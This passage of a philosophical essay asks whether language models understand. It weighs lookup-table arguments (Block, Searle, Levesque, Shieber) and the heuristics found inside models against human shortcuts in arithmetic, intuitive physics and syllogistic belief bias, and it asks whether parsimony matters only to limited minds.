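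Some people deny that looking inside a system could overturn the verdict. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by answers alone. A system understands a subject if its average score on questions about it is high enough, say 0.7 out of 1, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, say less than once in 1,000 questions. A complete table satisfies this definition, so they would have to say that Block's machine understands whatever an hour's conversation can cover. That is hard to believe, but it would be only a minor problem for their definition if no such table could exist.

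### What the book must contain

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) also relies on a book of replies. A person who knows no Chinese receives messages in Chinese, follows the instructions in a large book, and hands back replies that Chinese speakers can't distinguish from a native speaker's. Searle concluded that producing the right replies doesn't require understanding. Many critics answered that the person and the book together understand Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

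Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), objects that whether someone could memorise Searle's rulebook without learning Chinese depends on the book. If it were a good Chinese course, anyone who memorised it would learn the language. Searle's argument needs a book that lets someone produce the replies without teaching them Chinese, and Levesque doubts that such a book could exist. Since nobody knows what a complete book for Chinese would look like, he tests the idea on addition.

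In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. The person uses Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on, twenty levels deep. They turn to the chapter matching the first number, then the section matching the second, and so on, then copy out the number printed at the last level. The answers are always correct, but Levesque agrees with Searle that this isn't adding, even for someone who has memorised the book.

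Book A can't exist. Each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. That is far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10¹⁰⁰ and which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. A partial book wouldn't work either. Levesque took 10²⁰ entries to be about the most anyone could build, and a book of that size would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

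Book B is about the size of a pamphlet, with a table of 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and four short procedures for using it. The person starts at the right-hand column with a running total of 000 and uses the table to combine it with each of the column's twenty digits in turn. If the column ends at 094, he writes down 4 and starts the next column from 009. Levesque thinks that someone who learns Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the marks stand for numbers.

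Levesque argues that any book small enough to exist would have to do something similar. Since it can't store the answers, it has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If the method works for any list, he says, we would call it addition, however strange it looked. For example, in 1962 mathematicians discovered a way to multiply long numbers that takes far fewer steps than the school method and looks very different, yet nobody doubts that it is multiplication. Sensible replies in an open-ended Chinese conversation, Levesque adds, depend on the messages in a far more complicated way than a sum depends on its numbers. So if nobody can fake the sums, he sees no reason to think anyone could fake the Chinese.

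This last step is weaker than the rest. Unlike a list of numbers, which has one correct sum, a remark in conversation has many acceptable replies, and people forgive many mistakes. Block observes that people in a long test would misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine could do as well without being perfect.

The argument also proves less about understanding than it may seem to. Levesque says he doesn't need, for his purposes, to distinguish knowing how to speak a language, understanding what someone says and being intelligent. But the person with Book B is at best like Freeborn's second student, who can carry but can't say why carrying works. The size of the task shows only that the book must contain a procedure, as a pocket calculator does.

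### How long a table could last

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a machine like Block's could keep a conversation going. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. A conversation that carries n bits can go in 2ⁿ different ways, and the machine has to store something for each. A machine with S bits of storage can therefore last at most

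log₂ S ÷ 16.7 seconds.

A store that filled the observable universe, with one bit in every cube whose sides are one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres), would be vastly denser than any real memory. It would hold roughly 10¹⁸⁴ bits, enough for 36.6 seconds of conversation. Making its radius ten times larger would raise the limit only to 37.2 seconds, because each doubling of the storage adds one bit of conversation, or 0.06 seconds. Signals also take time to reach distant parts of the store and return, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would be enough for 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes that no memorising machine could pass anything worth calling a Turing test.

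In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before each is convinced that the other is conscious. A table of all such exchanges is finite, so computability theory cannot rule out a computer that gives the right replies. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, doubling with each additional bit. An opponent of machine intelligence could claim that every program able to convince someone in this way must grow like this. Aaronson points out that nobody has shown this to be true, and that there is little hope of proving it with present mathematics.

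Aaronson also discusses several critics who reply that Searle's story encourages us to imagine a simple program, such as an enormous table. If we imagine a compact, efficient program instead, we have to explain how it does so much with so little code. The critics think the explanation would have to mention abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, much as it would for a mind. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it seems to make a program sentient because of how its size grows. We can avoid this consequence and still accept most of the reply if we treat small size as evidence of how a program works, not as what makes it a mind.

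Block had anticipated the complaint about size. He estimated that an hour-long test would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded conversations. He answered that he was asking what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible, and a definition that counts it as intelligent is wrong even if no one could build it. He added that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tape might fit into a space the size of a head, and human psychology could still be just as it is.

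Levesque thinks it is empty to call such a book possible in principle, and compares it to a perpetual motion machine. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block is right in principle, but argues that passing the test is still overwhelming evidence that a machine isn't reading from a complete list, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist. Physical limits don't fix a definition of intelligence that applies to Block's machine, but they do constrain how any actual system that can converse for more than half a minute could work.

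We learn much less from lookup tables about systems that are neither complete tables nor obviously intelligent. Block suggests that a machine might do as well as most people with "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks". He takes the tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so it would respond to "My father is afraid of everybody" with a question about the speaker's father. ELIZA fooled people briefly, though rarely anyone who set out to test it.

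*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) maintains that the table in such arguments must be exhaustive, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. This seems right, but it limits what we can learn from the table. We are confident that Block's machine understands nothing because we know exactly how it works. That confidence doesn't carry over to a large set of heuristics, which works differently.

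### Counting heuristics against table entries

A lookup table for adding two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, one for each pair. The method researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which combines the sum's rough size with its last digit, needs far fewer. Suppose we divide the numbers into 20 ranges of five: 0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on. Knowing which ranges two numbers fall in narrows their sum to nine consecutive values, and the last digit then determines which one is right. For 36 + 59, the ranges are 35 to 39 and 55 to 59, so the sum is between 90 and 98. Its last digit is 5, so it must be 95.

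There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of ranges and 100 pairs of last digits. These 500 entries, with an instruction for combining them, give all 10,000 answers correctly. Each pair of last digits is used in 100 sums, and each pair of ranges in 25. A wrong entry for 6 and 9 would therefore make 100 sums wrong, whereas a wrong entry in a full table affects only one.

This saving soon stops being impressive as the numbers get longer:

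| Numbers below | Entries in a full table | Pairs of last digits | Pairs of ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 40,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 10²⁰ | 100 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

The list of range pairs grows as fast as the table and is always only 25 times smaller. To do better, the system has to calculate the rough size instead of listing pairs of ranges. If we number the ranges from 0, then 36 is in range 7 and 59 is in range 11. Adding 7 and 11 and multiplying by 5 gives 90, the bottom of the interval where the answer must lie. Finding the rough size is therefore a smaller addition problem that the same two heuristics can solve, and applying them repeatedly gives a general procedure for addition. For ten-digit numbers, thirteen rounds reduce the problem to adding single digits. If the system can tell which range a number falls in, the only table it needs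 is one of 100 digit sums.

A bag of heuristics that covers far more cases than it has parts must reuse some of them many times. If a book with 10²⁰ entries gives the right answer for 10²⁰⁰ lists, and every answer uses at least one entry, then at least one entry must be used for 10¹⁸⁰ or more lists.

However, the argument from size doesn't show that every list must go through the same procedure. Levesque also describes a Book D, which works like Book B but handles two columns at a time, using a 100 × 100 table. A combined book could have the reader use Book B if the first number is odd and Book D if it is even. It would be small enough to carry around and always right, yet it would contain two methods where one would do. We could keep adding methods until the book became too big to build. The argument from size requires shared structure among the cases, and a patchwork of a thousand good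 procedures has plenty of that without one rule covering every case.

It also doesn't apply to tasks small enough to memorise. Llama3-8B has 8 billion weights, so even at one bit per weight, the 836,000 bits of answers to additions of numbers up to 300 would take up about 0.01 per cent of the model. Our reason for thinking that the model adds by heuristics is the ablation experiments, not a lack of room to store the answers.

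But if each of the model's weights takes 16 bits, a table of that size could cover only about 2.2 seconds of conversation, or seven words, by Shieber's formula. So language models that converse at length must reuse what they have stored. The calculation doesn't show whether they reuse a few general principles or a very large number of phrases, associations and local rules.

### How short is short enough?

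Even if a table the size of the universe is too long for understanding and a pamphlet is short enough, one of Levesque's comparisons suggests that there is no threshold between them. Suppose that someone has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ entries in all. Book C explains how to use it repeatedly to add a list of twenty numbers, keeping track of what to carry. Levesque counts this as adding. In effect, the person works in base ten billion, where each ten-digit number is a single digit. But he says that the person isn't adding if they use the same device just once, to find the sum of two ten-digit numbers.

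The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the table of 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. It is a mere list if a system has nothing else, but in Book D it serves as the digit table. Someone adding in binary needs a digit table with only 4 entries. Levesque's criterion is whether the method extends to other lists of numbers. Book B would need perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length, whereas Book A would have to grow without end. This distinction is principled, but it concerns what a method can do beyond its present task, and a long method might extend further than a short one.

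Alexander Pruss (2024) proposes a threshold that does depend on size. He imagines a machine that stores the best move for each of the 10⁴⁰ legal positions in chess, and says that it doesn't think about chess. He would allow a machine into the Turing test only if its memory is within an order of magnitude of a human's. This is a sensible rule for running a test, since it makes a table of replies useless, but it looks arbitrary as a condition for understanding. A being with a thousand times our memory would fail, however well it used that memory, only because we remember less.

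Another test could be how the resources a mechanism needs grow with the task. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the job of intelligence is to avoid the exponential explosion of search, and Block considers a definition that adds this requirement. He replies that some variant of his machine might qualify if a system need only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes. Requiring a system to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude people, because human thinking may also work only by postponing it.

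Slow growth may not be sufficient either. Block describes a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It can continue for a decade with the same equipment because it keeps solving the same equations, but Block thought it arguably wasn't intelligent. Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far. ELIZA is a simpler example of why we shouldn't judge a program by its length, since a version of it takes only about two hundred lines of code.

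Chen and colleagues fault LOOK-UP because, unlike EQUATION, it doesn't explicitly represent how distance depends on time. Length is a clue to this difference, not the difference itself. A system that represents a dependence can be shorter because it doesn't have to store each of its consequences. There are many arrangements between the 10,000-entry table and the 100 digit sums that carrying needs, including the 500-entry scheme above. Each captures more of how sums depend on their digits than the full table does, and no particular number of entries marks where understanding begins.

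## Heuristics in human understanding

Psychologists have found that people depend heavily on shortcuts and on competing mental processes that run in parallel. If relying on overlapping heuristics ruled out understanding, ordinary people would not understand much of what they seem to understand, and few critics of language models want to go that far. A model's reliance on heuristics may therefore not be enough to disqualify it, a reply that Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge. But the reply works only if people do understand the subject in question and their shortcuts have the features that made us doubt the model.

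### How children add

In 1972 two psychologists proposed that young children add small numbers by a single method, starting from the larger number and counting up by the smaller. For 3 + 6, a child would think "six" and then count "seven, eight, nine". Children's solution times fitted this well, rising with the size of the smaller number. In *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies*, Robert Siegler (1987) timed children from kindergarten to second grade and asked them after each sum how they had worked it out. The pooled times again fitted the single method. But the children reported counting up from the larger number on only about a third of the sums. On the rest they remembered the answer, counted out both numbers from one, turned the sum into an easier one or guessed. Most children used at least three methods.

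Siegler compares development to overlapping waves. Each new strategy appears, spreads and eventually fades, but a child uses several at any age. When he and Eric Jenkins followed a few four- and five-year-olds for some weeks, the children who discovered counting up from the larger number kept using their older methods. They also chose sensibly among them, usually recalling the answers to easy sums and counting out the hard ones.

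So a child who understands small sums may have no single mechanism for them. Counting out both numbers or counting up from the larger gives her the right answer for any two whole numbers if she doesn't slip. Each method produces an answer by itself, so her methods mostly duplicate one another. The heuristics in Llama3-8B are different, because a neuron that responds to sums between 150 and 180 can't produce an answer alone. Siegler's findings are a good reply to the claim that understanding requires one method per subject, but a weaker reply to the complaint that each of the machine's rules is partial or approximate.

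One of the children's shortcuts also depends on a connection between facts. Counting up from six to solve 3 + 6 works only because 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 have the same answer. A child may use this shortcut without being able to explain why it works, but if she can explain it, she has grasped something about how sums relate to one another while using a shortcut.

### Physics in pieces

Intuitive physics looks more like a bag of heuristics. If you put your hand over the nozzle of a vacuum cleaner, the pitch of the motor rises. Many people say this is because the motor has to work harder against the obstruction. In fact it is moving less air, so it has less work to do and speeds up. Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, traces the mistake to an intuition that more effort brings more result and more resistance brings less. This intuition works well for pushing furniture. In *Knowledge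 in Pieces* (1988), he argues that novices have many such intuitions, each triggered by certain situations, and that these do not form a theory.

Michael McCloskey defended the opposite view in *Naive Theories of Motion* (1983). He thought novices hold a fairly coherent theory, similar to a medieval one, in which a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out. He and his colleagues had found, for instance, that many students expect a ball shot out of a curved tube to keep curving.

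The two camps have tested whether children's ideas of force are consistent, and their results disagree. Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002, *The Changing Meanings of Force*) questioned Greek children of different ages and could assign most of them to one of a few consistent ideas of force. When diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004, *Coherence Versus Fragmentation in the Development of the Concept of Force*) ran a version of the study with American students, they found much less consistency.

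If diSessa is right, people deal with moving objects every day using something close to a bag of heuristics, so anyone who thinks an ordinary adult has some understanding of how things move must accept that heuristics can provide it. If McCloskey is right, the example no longer supports the reply, but it raises a different problem for the ideal of parsimony, because his novices explain many cases with a single false principle.

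A difference between experts and novices gives the ideal some support. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems that featured the same objects, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that they would solve by the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when one involved a spring and another an inclined plane.

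The undergraduates had been taught those laws but weren't in the habit of seeing which problems a law connected. Both groups sorted the problems into about the same number of piles, between eight and nine on average, but the experts' categories were better because an expert who knew a problem's category knew how to begin. This suggests that as people gain expertise, their knowledge becomes better connected at least as much as it becomes more economical. The study was small, though, and textbook authors write problems to illustrate particular laws, which may make the experts' way of sorting look more natural than it would outside a classroom. DiSessa also thinks that the old intuitions survive in experts, who learn when to rely on them.

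### Believable conclusions

Logic is a harder test for human understanding, because here we know exactly which answers are right. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Consider an example given in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
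- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

Most people would agree with the conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. Then both premises could be true and the conclusion would be false. If we swap "addictive things" and "cigarettes" throughout, the form stays the same but the conclusion becomes "some cigarettes are not addictive". People often accept the first version and usually reject the second, although both are invalid.

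Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured how strongly belief biases judgments of validity. They asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises, and varied validity and believability separately. According to Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), people accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. They accepted 46% of unbelievable conclusions when the argument was valid and 8% when it was invalid.

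Across the full paper's three experiments, Evans and colleagues found that logic affected people's judgments as much as belief did, although those rates could suggest that people ignore logic whenever they like the conclusion. Belief mattered more on invalid arguments than on valid ones. The researchers also recorded what people said while reasoning. According to *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, those who started from the conclusion tended to go by belief, and those who started from the premises reasoned better.

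Few of us would say these people had no understanding of what follows from what. They reject nearly every invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and half the time they accept a conclusion they think is false because they see that it follows. Their understanding is unreliable, and it competes with the heuristic of accepting what they already believe.

### The same bias in language models

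*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that both people and language models were strongly affected by what a syllogism was about, and that both tended to call an argument valid if they found its conclusion believable.

Newer figures allow a closer comparison. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms about ordinary categories such as labradors, dogs and cats. One of the valid but unbelievable ones runs from "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" to "Some dogs are cats". Their main results come from two models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues report how often the models were right, which we can convert into the share of conclusions accepted:

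| Conclusion | Argument | People, 1983 | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | Valid | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Believable | Invalid | 92% | 33% | 9% |
| Unbelievable | Valid | 46% | 61% | 61% |
| Unbelievable | Invalid | 8% | 2% | 3% |

Believability shifts the models' judgements in the same direction as people's, but by less. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, it changes the acceptance rate by 65 percentage points in people, 35 in Qwen2.5-32B and 21 in Qwen3-14B. When the models write out their reasoning first, the changes are only 10 and 1 points. The models also make different errors. People typically accept invalid arguments for things they believe, whereas Qwen3-14B seldom does this and mainly errs by rejecting valid arguments for false conclusions. The materials and instructions differed, so we shouldn't rely on the exact numbers, but the models are plainly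 no worse than the people on this test.

Beckmann and Queloz think researchers have found a circuit in such models that handles logical form correctly, and that the models go wrong because mechanisms that respond to content drown it out. Neither of the two studies they cite quite supports this.

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights. They gave it the beginning of a syllogism, "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and compared the scores it gave B and C as the next word. Early in the network, some attention heads favour B because B followed "all A are" earlier in the text. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, and one head then lowers its score. Later heads copy C to the final position. Switching this circuit off lowered performance on both letters and real words. The circuit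 alone did as well as the whole network on letters and on true premises, but worse on false premises such as "All people are blond".

Kim and colleagues conclude that world knowledge, carried by other heads, contaminates the circuit. Their second piece of evidence comes from changing the subject of the argument, from pilots to some other group, which should make no difference to whether C beats B. The change had almost no effect when the arguments used letters, but it reduced C's lead when they used real words, though the size of the reduction varied greatly between arguments.

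This shows that content matters, but not that it overrides the circuit. If the other heads were overriding a sound mechanism, the circuit should do better alone than with them. On false premises it did worse alone, so on balance the other heads seem to have helped. The circuit is also a doubtful example of understanding logical form. The rule "avoid the term that appeared twice" gives the right answer for this kind of syllogism, but a rule like that might just as readily give C after "All A are B. All C are B", where "All A are C" doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms, all of them valid, and the model's accuracy ranged from 84% on one to 4% on another. They say the mechanism differs from the way a human expert applies rules of inference. It looks like another useful heuristic that ignores content.

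The other study, *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025), shows that models carry more information about validity than their answers reveal, though it doesn't identify a circuit. The researchers stored a model's internal activity on arguments they had labelled valid or invalid. For each new argument, they found the most similar stored cases and used them to decide which direction to push the model's activity. In Llama 3.2 3B, this raised accuracy from 78% to 93% and cut the effect of content to about a quarter of its original size.

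Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse validity with truth because they represent the two similarly, an explanation that doesn't require two competing mechanisms. They subtracted a model's average activity when it answered "invalid" from its average activity when it answered "valid" to get a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using simple statements the model judged true or false. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For directions representing two unrelated properties, the similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth direction while the model was judging an argument could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid". Models in which the two directions were closer also showed more bias. The researchers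 conjecture that this comes from the training text, where most valid arguments have true premises, so models have had little reason to distinguish "it follows" from "it is true".

Psychologists disagree about what causes the bias in people. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* lists several theories. In one, people accept an argument if they like its conclusion and think hard about it only if they don't. In another, they look for a situation that makes the premises true, and search for a counterexample only if the conclusion seems wrong. In both theories, people stop reasoning too early, which is different from storing two ideas too close together. People and models show similar patterns of answers, but it is unproven that similar mechanisms produce them. The reply about human shortcuts depends only on the pattern. It holds if people are biased and still understand something,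 whatever causes the bias.

### Can people override their shortcuts?

Beckmann and Queloz answer this reply by saying that people have a distinctive ability to notice and override their heuristics, and that over time people explain the world by fewer and more general principles. These are separate claims, and there is better evidence for the ability to override heuristics.

People do sometimes override belief. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 people and found them slower and less accurate when the validity of an argument conflicted with the believability of its conclusion. Someone who judged only by belief would have no reason to slow down. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* proposes that belief and logic operate in parallel, and that people notice the conflict and need time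 to resolve it.

People often judge an argument wrongly when its logic conflicts with their beliefs. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, a medical study that used a short syllogism test, found that people got 99% of answers right when belief agreed with logic and 55% when it didn't. An earlier study had found 97% and 43%. Since the only possible answers were yes and no, 55% is close to chance. People can override a heuristic, but if understanding required doing so regularly, many people would not count as understanding.

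This ability may also be less distinctive than Beckmann and Queloz suggest. The circuit in GPT-2 Medium corrects an error introduced by an earlier part of the network. Nothing in the network monitors its own reasoning the way a person does when they stop and think "wait, that doesn't follow". But if what matters is that a better process can override a worse one, the difference between people and models is a matter of how often and how flexibly this happens. The steering experiments point to a remaining gap, because Valentino and colleagues had to build the correction and apply it from outside, whereas a person who slows down over an odd conclusion does it without help.

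### Who strives for fewer principles?

It isn't clear whom the claim about general principles describes. Einstein's ideal of the fewest assumptions was an aim for science. Science, as an institution with journals and textbooks, took generations to produce the laws that Chi's doctoral students used to sort their problems. Those students were taught the laws and didn't find them by striving for parsimony. The undergraduates had met the same laws but still sorted the problems by objects such as springs and slopes.

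There is some evidence that ordinary people also prefer simplicity. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* reports preregistered experiments in which people saw a scatter of points and chose which of two flower beds it came from. When both beds fitted the points equally well, people leaned towards the one with the simpler shape. They did so even when they were told to pick the closest bed and the preference led to wrong answers. Artificial neural networks trained on the same task favoured simpler shapes only if the training rewarded it.

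This supports Beckmann and Queloz on one point, since people came to the task with a preference for simplicity that the networks lacked. But choosing the simpler of two shapes is very different from looking for a principle behind one's knowledge of a subject, and the experiments used only four pairs of shapes. A preference that persists when it leads to mistakes also behaves like a heuristic. One reviewer doubted that people could calculate the penalties for complexity on the fly, and wondered whether they use simple rules to approximate them. If they do, the human preference for simplicity is itself partly a heuristic.

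Even if people do strive for unity, it is unclear whether the striving matters or only what it achieves. Einstein spent much of his later life looking for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism, and he didn't find one. A student today can learn from a textbook how electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force fit together, and so understand a connection that Einstein, despite his striving, never did. The modular addition network did not strive in the ordinary sense, yet Beckmann and Queloz credit it with principled understanding. They describe the effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as a pursuit of simplicity. If such a penalty counts as pursuit, then large language models, which are often trained with it, differ from people in how strong the pursuit is and how far it gets.

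Striving for a general principle may still justify trust, as Beckmann and Queloz think, because someone who is looking for one will keep correcting her shortcuts when they fail. But that is a reason to rely on her in future, and a person can understand a subject now without looking for a general principle.

A baker may have dozens of rules and never have wondered whether any of them have a common cause. She uses less yeast when the kitchen is hot, adds more water to wholemeal flour, and bakes sweet dough in a cooler oven because it browns quickly. A food chemist can derive several of these rules from a few facts about enzymes and starch, and understands some things about bread that the baker doesn't, such as why a hot kitchen and a cold refrigerator affect dough through the same mechanism. But it would be strange to say that the baker doesn't understand baking. If the dough has to wait three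 hours, or she runs out of white flour, she can say what will happen and what she would do about it. On Woodward's account, that is understanding. She also connects her rules to one another, since she knows that using less yeast gives her more time before the oven has to be hot.

We credit the baker with understanding dough without knowing whether she has a compact model of it in her head. A defender of parsimony could say that she has one but can't state it, and perhaps she does, but nobody has looked. If the defender won't credit her with understanding until someone finds the model, then the claim that understanding requires one becomes a claim about brains that has hardly any evidence behind it.

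Children who add in several ways, people who are half persuaded by believable conclusions, and the baker all rely on heuristics and understand something, so relying on heuristics doesn't exclude understanding. But it doesn't guarantee understanding either, because people clearly use some shortcuts without it. The philosopher Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, argues that limited reasoners often reach more accurate conclusions with shortcuts than by trying to follow ideal rules. For example, you can guess whether Munich or Dortmund is larger by picking the one you have heard of. You will probably be right, but Karlan regards this as a strategy for rational guessing, and it teaches you nothing about why one city outgrew the other. He also points out that shortcuts lose their accuracy when the conditions that made them work change.

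We credit the baker with understanding because of what she can do with her rules, including noticing when a loaf has gone wrong and working out which rule caused the problem. A child who forgets what 3 + 6 makes can count it out. To defend a language model by analogy with these people, we have to show that it has similar abilities, and finding that it also contains many heuristics doesn't show that.

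## Whether parsimony matters only to limited minds

Another defence of language models starts from a difference between them and people. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once and has one lifetime to learn in, so she needs principles that each cover many cases. A model with billions of weights can store thousands of narrow rules for a single task and apply them all at the same time. Perhaps we admire parsimony only because we have bounded minds, with limited memory, limited time to compute and limited means of communicating. The argument runs:

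1. People value parsimony because their memory, time and means of communication are scarce.
2. These limits do not bind a large language model as they bind people.
3. Therefore, a model's lack of parsimony does not count against its understanding.

The argument that parsimony matters only to limited minds fails if people have a good reason to value it besides their own limits. A traveller with a small suitcase packs one coat that will do for both rain and cold. Someone with a van doesn't need to save space, but he should still take that coat if it is the warmest one he owns.

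### Economy of thought

Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher, gave the claim about scarcity its classic form. In *The Science of Mechanics* (1883), he described science as an economy of thought, presenting the facts as completely as possible with the least mental effort. One of his examples is refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water. It is much easier to remember that the sine of the angle in air is always the same multiple, about 1.33, of the sine of the angle in water than to remember the angle of every ray anyone has measured. A ray that arrives at 30 degrees from the perpendicular continues at about 22 degrees, and one that arrives at 60 degrees continues at about 41.

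Mach thought that nature contains only particular cases, and that laws are our device for reconstructing them. In 1872 he wrote that science would never have arisen if all the individual facts we wanted were immediately accessible to us. Max Planck objected in 1908 that saving effort was the last thing on the minds of Copernicus, Kepler and Newton, who believed that their laws described something real. If Planck is right, a mind with unlimited memory but no knowledge of the laws could still be missing something.

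In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) explains much of what is distinctive about human thought, such as learning from few examples and teaching through language, as a response to limits on time, computation and communication. People have one lifetime to learn in and a brain they can't enlarge, and they can't copy what they know into someone else's head. Engineers can loosen all three limits for a machine by training it on more text than anyone could read, adding hardware and copying its weights to another machine. Griffiths was writing about intelligence in general, but a short principle helps people with all three limits.

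Angela Potochnik, a philosopher of science, makes a related claim about explanation in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She thinks the world's causes are too entangled for anyone to grasp them all, so scientists pick out one causal pattern at a time and simplify or distort the rest, as when a physicist ignores air resistance. A good explanation gives particular people a grasp of a pattern they care about, so its quality depends partly on what they can take in. This gives the bounded-mind reply only limited support, because Potochnik holds that the patterns exist in the world. A mind with more capacity than ours would still have reason to follow these patterns, and to follow more of them at once.

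Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct Fit to Nature*, doubt that brains are parsimonious. Given enough adjustable connections and enough closely spaced examples, a network can handle new cases by interpolating between those it has seen, without finding the simple rule that generated them. They think that brains and artificial networks both learn like this, and compare this learning to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without any grasp of principles.

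More data would make PIECES, the imaginary system that predicts falls with five straight-line rules, much more accurate within the range of its examples but would help much less beyond it. If we give it fifty rules, one for each tenth of a second, its largest error in the first five seconds drops from 1.2 metres to 1.2 centimetres. At ten seconds, its prediction rises only from 343 metres to 365, while the formula gives 490. Hasson and colleagues accept that direct fitting works only within the range that the examples cover. They also leave open how people's ability to reason with explicit rules could come from a brain that works this way. If they are right about brains, the contrast between people and models applies mainly to deliberate reasoning, where people have to manage with very little working memory.

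### How Beckmann and Queloz use the reply

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Beckmann and Queloz ask whether a lack of parsimony should defeat the claim that language models understand. They answer that people have to seek parsimony because they can't hold a thousand independent heuristics in working memory. For a language model "there are no such constraints", so it can use many simple rules where we would need one good one. They conclude that parsimony "may not be a necessary condition for all forms of understanding".

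The words "all forms of" make this a modest conclusion. The highest of their three tiers of understanding is grasping a principle that unifies many facts, and a model that has only a large collection of simple rules hasn't reached it. The reply can therefore defend the view that a model has concepts or tracks the state of the world, but it can't show that the model has principled understanding.

A later version, which cites work from 2026, gives more weight to the drawbacks of messiness, which the earlier version had left to a footnote about Kumar and colleagues. Beckmann and Queloz still hold that models may understand without parsimony. But they end their discussion of heuristics by warning that, since whatever a model genuinely understands is mixed up with "a sprawl of shallower heuristics", it can't justify the trust we place in more parsimonious minds. The two positions are consistent,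 because we can believe that someone understands a subject and still hesitate to rely on her answers if we can't tell which of them come from her understanding.

Their earlier inference, from different limits to different standards, resembles one that philosophers make about rationality. Thorstad argues in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that what is rational for someone to do depends on her abilities and on how much time and effort it takes her to use them. Nobody can require us to carry out reasoning that is beyond us, any more than they can require us to lift a five-ton boulder. Someone who can think for longer may have reason to do so.

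A model's huge memory may explain why it never needed a unifying principle, but it doesn't follow that the model understands the subject without one. We excuse a person who can't lift a boulder, but they still haven't lifted it. Whether the model understands depends on whether understanding consists partly in having such a principle, and facts about memory can't settle that.

### When simple models help scientists

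Scientists face a similar question about their own models, which can now be as large as their computers allow. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reviews what parsimony does for science. The success of very complex models at tasks such as predicting protein shapes prompted the review. The paper distinguishes two properties that scientists call parsimony. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or rules. It is parsimonious by constraints if it is inflexible, so that it can fit few possible results. The two usually go together, because each adjustable part lets a model fit more results. But quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many parts and makes extremely precise predictions.

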